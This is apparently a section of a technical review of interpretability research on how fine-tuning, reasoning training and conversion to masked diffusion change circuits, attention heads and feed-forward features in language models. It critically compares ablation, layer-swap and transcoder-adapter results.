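| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
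| 1.5B | Only in the reasoning circuit | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Only in the starting circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Only in the reasoning circuit | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Only in the starting circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

Park and colleagues' claim that switching off the new heads consistently lowers performance is true only of the smaller model. In the larger one, three of the four scores rose. Even in the smaller model, switching off heads that had supposedly dropped out of the circuit lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more than switching off the new ones did. The AIME sets are also too small for differences of a few points to mean much.

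### Built by training, or already present

A head that newly enters a circuit after fine-tuning may have done the same job before, with a score just below the cut-off. Park and colleagues simplified their circuits with a threshold of 0.1, so a head whose strongest edge rose from 0.09 to 0.11 would count as new. A head whose strongest edge rose from 0.11 to 0.90 would count as old, although it changed far more.

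When Park and colleagues switched off some of the heads that supervised fine-tuning had added to the circuit, scores on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 fell to about zero. The unablated scores in that comparison are the starting model's, so these heads were apparently essential before the training that was supposed to have created them. But zeroing a head also removes any constant signal that later layers depend on, so the collapse doesn't show that the heads did anything specific to mathematics.

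A gentler method, which replaces each head's output with its average, did not show that the new heads mattered more than the original ones. In a trial on the smaller DeepSeek model, the AMC score fell from about 60% to about 50% whether the researchers applied this method to five reasoning heads or to five heads from the starting model's circuit.

Heads can also enter a circuit without training. Park and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's thinking mode with its direct mode and found many heads that were active only in direct mode. Both modes use the same weights, so the prompt must have caused the difference. This is a problem for the main comparison, where each model's circuit was identified using text in that model's own style. A head that responds to "Okay, so I have this problem" may look new only because nobody ran the starting model on that text. Running both models on both kinds of text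 would separate the effect of training from the effect of the input.

The score used to select heads also matters. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) examines two models trained with reinforcement learning, one dense and one 75% sparse. It uses a routing score to pick ten heads for each of nine tasks, then patches each of the model's 1,024 heads to measure its actual effect on the loss. In the dense model, 32 of the 90 selections were among the 100 heads with the largest effects for their task. Random selection would have produced about nine, so the score is informative, but most of its selections were outside the top 100.

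Ranking heads by their measured effects doesn't guarantee a stable comparison either. The top-ten lists for the dense and sparse models had an average overlap of 0.00585, which corresponds to one shared head across all nine tasks, about what chance would give. Either the two models rely on different heads, or lists this short are too unstable to compare.

Restoring a head's base weights inside the fine-tuned model is a more direct test of whether training created the head's function. Gupta and colleagues did this with six of the heads involved in following hints, and the model still followed hints about as often as before. They also found signs of the same function in base models. In plain text, the strongest of the three heads that read the hint ranked first or second in attention to the hinted letter among all heads in its range of layers. This evidence covers only attention, because they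 didn't patch single heads in the base models.

### Fine-tuned late layers on a base model's early layers

Even if fine-tuning creates no new attention heads, it may change how early and late layers interact. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by feeding the state produced by the base model's early layers into the fine-tuned model's late layers. If the late layers still have their usual effect, they can work with what the base model computes; otherwise, they depend on changes that fine-tuning made to earlier layers.

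The test starts where the two models, given the same text, first choose different next tokens. Let Y be the logit of the fine-tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. Let U be the state from the early layers and L the late layers, each of which can come from the base model (B) or the fine-tuned one (D). Swapping in the fine-tuned late layers has an effect of

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

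when the early state comes from the base model, and

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

when it comes from the fine-tuned model. The interaction, C = Δ_D − Δ_B, measures how much the late change depends on the early one.

Zhou split Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32 and tested seven models fine-tuned from it, including OpenMath2, which specialises in mathematics. On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.43 logits when given the base model's early state and 3.28 when given OpenMath2's own. The difference, called the interaction, was −0.15 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of what the late layers had learned therefore worked without fine-tuning in the early layers.

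The instruction-tuned models were different. These are the interactions on 1,400 mixed prompts:

| Model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu 3, supervised stage | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | +1.39 |
| Meta's instruct model | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu 3, final | +2.20 |

Zhou trained two copies further on code and biomedical text. Both became better at predicting text from their domains, but their interactions on these prompts were close to zero, so more training alone doesn't create the dependence.

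The released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of each base model to give the same answers in four formats, such as plain text or a reversed string. The prompts named the format with an ordinary instruction for one copy and a made-up code for the other. Both copies learned the task almost perfectly, but the interaction was larger with the codes, by 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was larger with the codes in all six pairs of runs. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers can already process a familiar instruction, whereas a new code needs early processing that the base model lacks.

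This is good evidence that training can divide the same behaviour between layers in different ways. It doesn't show that training created new connections, and Zhou cautions that C does not identify a circuit. Suppose the early layers send a signal of strength u and the late layers multiply it by v, so that Y = uv. If fine-tuning raises both u and v from 1 to 2, the change in v adds 1 to Y with the base model's u and 2 with the fine-tuned model's u. C is therefore 1, even though only the strengths have changed and the parts are connected as before.

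### A sparse description of reasoning training

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, described the change itself instead of comparing two circuits. They studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it. In each layer, they kept the base model's feed-forward network and added a small network T, trained so that

base feed-forward(x) + T(x) ≈ fine-tuned feed-forward(x).

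T has 8,192 features per layer, and a penalty keeps nearly all of them inactive on any given token. The researchers trained five versions, whose averages range from 0.1 to 10 active features per layer per token. Attention and all the other parts came from the reasoning model.

A hybrid that combined the base model's feed-forward networks with the reasoning model's other parts, with no added features, showed little sign of reasoning. Its most probable next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time. The sparsest adapter reduced this to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%. With adapters, the hybrid also produced answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its gain in accuracy. Changes to attention heads, including the new heads Park and colleagues describe, therefore cannot explain the reasoning model's behaviour on their own.

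Few of the features seem to be specific to reasoning. Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content, and 8.6% were related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of reasoning training may come from subject knowledge, though counting features is a rough way to measure this.

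They traced one reasoning behavior, the tendency to write words such as "wait" and reconsider, to 5,623 features, or 2.4% of the total. Most of these promote hesitation words, and the others respond to fixed markers in the prompt. Removing these features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and the average answer length from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Adding only these features to the hybrid produced frequent hesitation.

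In the example Hu and colleagues examined most closely, the model reached the right answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". The features behind this word drew on base-model representations and prompt markers. The team found no meaningful contribution from the number 70 and no added feature that checked the answer. Training had attached a new output to old representations, so the change most resembles a new connection between old parts.

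The method cannot classify every change this way, because it describes any difference in the feed-forward networks as added features. Suppose fine-tuning doubles one neuron's output. The difference is one extra copy of that neuron, so the adapter would represent it as one added feature, even though fine-tuning only strengthened an existing neuron. Hu and colleagues note that a feature's computation belongs to the fine-tuned model by construction, but the representation it takes as input may already exist in the base model.

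### When the objective changes

Converting a language model to masked diffusion is a more drastic kind of further training. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the text before it. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens, often over several rounds, and can use text on both sides. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with its converted version, Dream-7B, and Llama-2-7B with its converted version, DiffuLLaMA-7B.

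They used four tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI): complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- Greater-than: continue a sentence with a year later than the one already mentioned.
- Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target.
- Infilling: restore a missing phrase using the text on both sides.

For each task and pair, they took 500 examples that both models solved and kept each model's 1,000 highest-scoring edges. They also calculated the circuit's average depth, weighting each layer by its importance. The shared-edge counts below follow from the overlaps they report.

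| Task | Original model | Edges shared after conversion | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen2.5 | about 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| IOI | Llama-2 | about 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen2.5 | about 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | Llama-2 | about 100 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 | about 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | Llama-2 | about 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
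| Infilling | Qwen2.5 | about 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | Llama-2 | about 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The IOI circuit survived best. It stayed in the later layers and kept some of its most important edges. In both Qwen and Dream, the top edge runs from the same attention head in layer 24 to the output, and the top three edges in Llama-2 are also the top three in DiffuLLaMA. Ablating the shared edges cut IOI accuracy to 28%, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at 92%. Much of the greater-than circuit also survived in Qwen, but less survived in Llama-2.

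The circuit for Countdown changed most. Almost none of its important edges stayed the same, and it moved towards the start of the network. Ablating selected components in early layers of a diffusion model reduced accuracy from 91% to 35%, while control ablations reduced it only to 89%. Kong and colleagues analysed only problems that both models could solve, so they found this change even where the original model already had a working method. This excluded problems that only the diffusion model could solve, where a new mechanism would be most likely.

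Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits for tasks that depend on earlier text and reorganises circuits for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The circuits' depths fit this conclusion better than their shared edges do. In Qwen, the infilling circuit kept more edges than the IOI circuit, although infilling needs text from both sides. The size of the infilling circuit's shift in depth is also uncertain, because its average layer was about 10.6 in a separate test with two or four rounds of filling in, compared with 3.8 in the main results.

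Edge counts depend heavily on the method. A different way of corrupting the IOI prompts gave about 560 shared edges. Low counts are also hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic study, 357 of one model's top 1,000 edges for addition and subtraction were also among its top 1,000 for multiplication and division. Larger models have more edges, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but keeping 320 edges for the same task is not obviously strong preservation.

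These changes may be due to something other than the new objective, because conversion also brought new data, a different way of generating text and attention in both directions. The researchers didn't separate these effects, and they caution that 1,000 edges are not a complete circuit. Still, the Countdown results are the strongest evidence in these studies that further training from pretrained weights can reorganise how a model does a task. The results provide little evidence about ordinary post-training, which keeps the autoregressive setup.

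### Path loss and circuits in the same models

No published study seems to have measured both the loss along the straight path between two language models' weights and the circuits in each model. Lubana and colleagues came closest, but they studied image classifiers and tested which features the models relied on, not which internal parts produced the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on model internals, discusses their work and likewise notes that models with no loss barrier between them do not necessarily use the same mechanism.

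Wang and Zhou both studied the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In Wang's 2026 path test, loss on Wikipedia text stayed nearly flat as the instruct models' blocks moved to the base values. Zhou found positive interactions in both pairs, and Mistral's, at 2.53 logits, was the largest among the five model families in a broader test. A nearly flat path is therefore compatible with late layers that depend on what fine-tuning changed earlier in the network. However, the two studies used different text, and an interaction can come from changed strengths alone.

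Yang and colleagues found that an equal mixture of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than the starting model on AIME 2024. Hu and colleagues found that much of the change between the same two models has a sparse description in terms of features. A change that looks simple in those terms may therefore not interpolate well, although Yang and colleagues measured accuracy, not loss.

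Wang and colleagues' arithmetic models would suit a combined test because they are small and their circuits reportedly changed during fine-tuning. For each mixture of the base and fine-tuned weights, one could extract a circuit and measure the loss on both arithmetic and general text.
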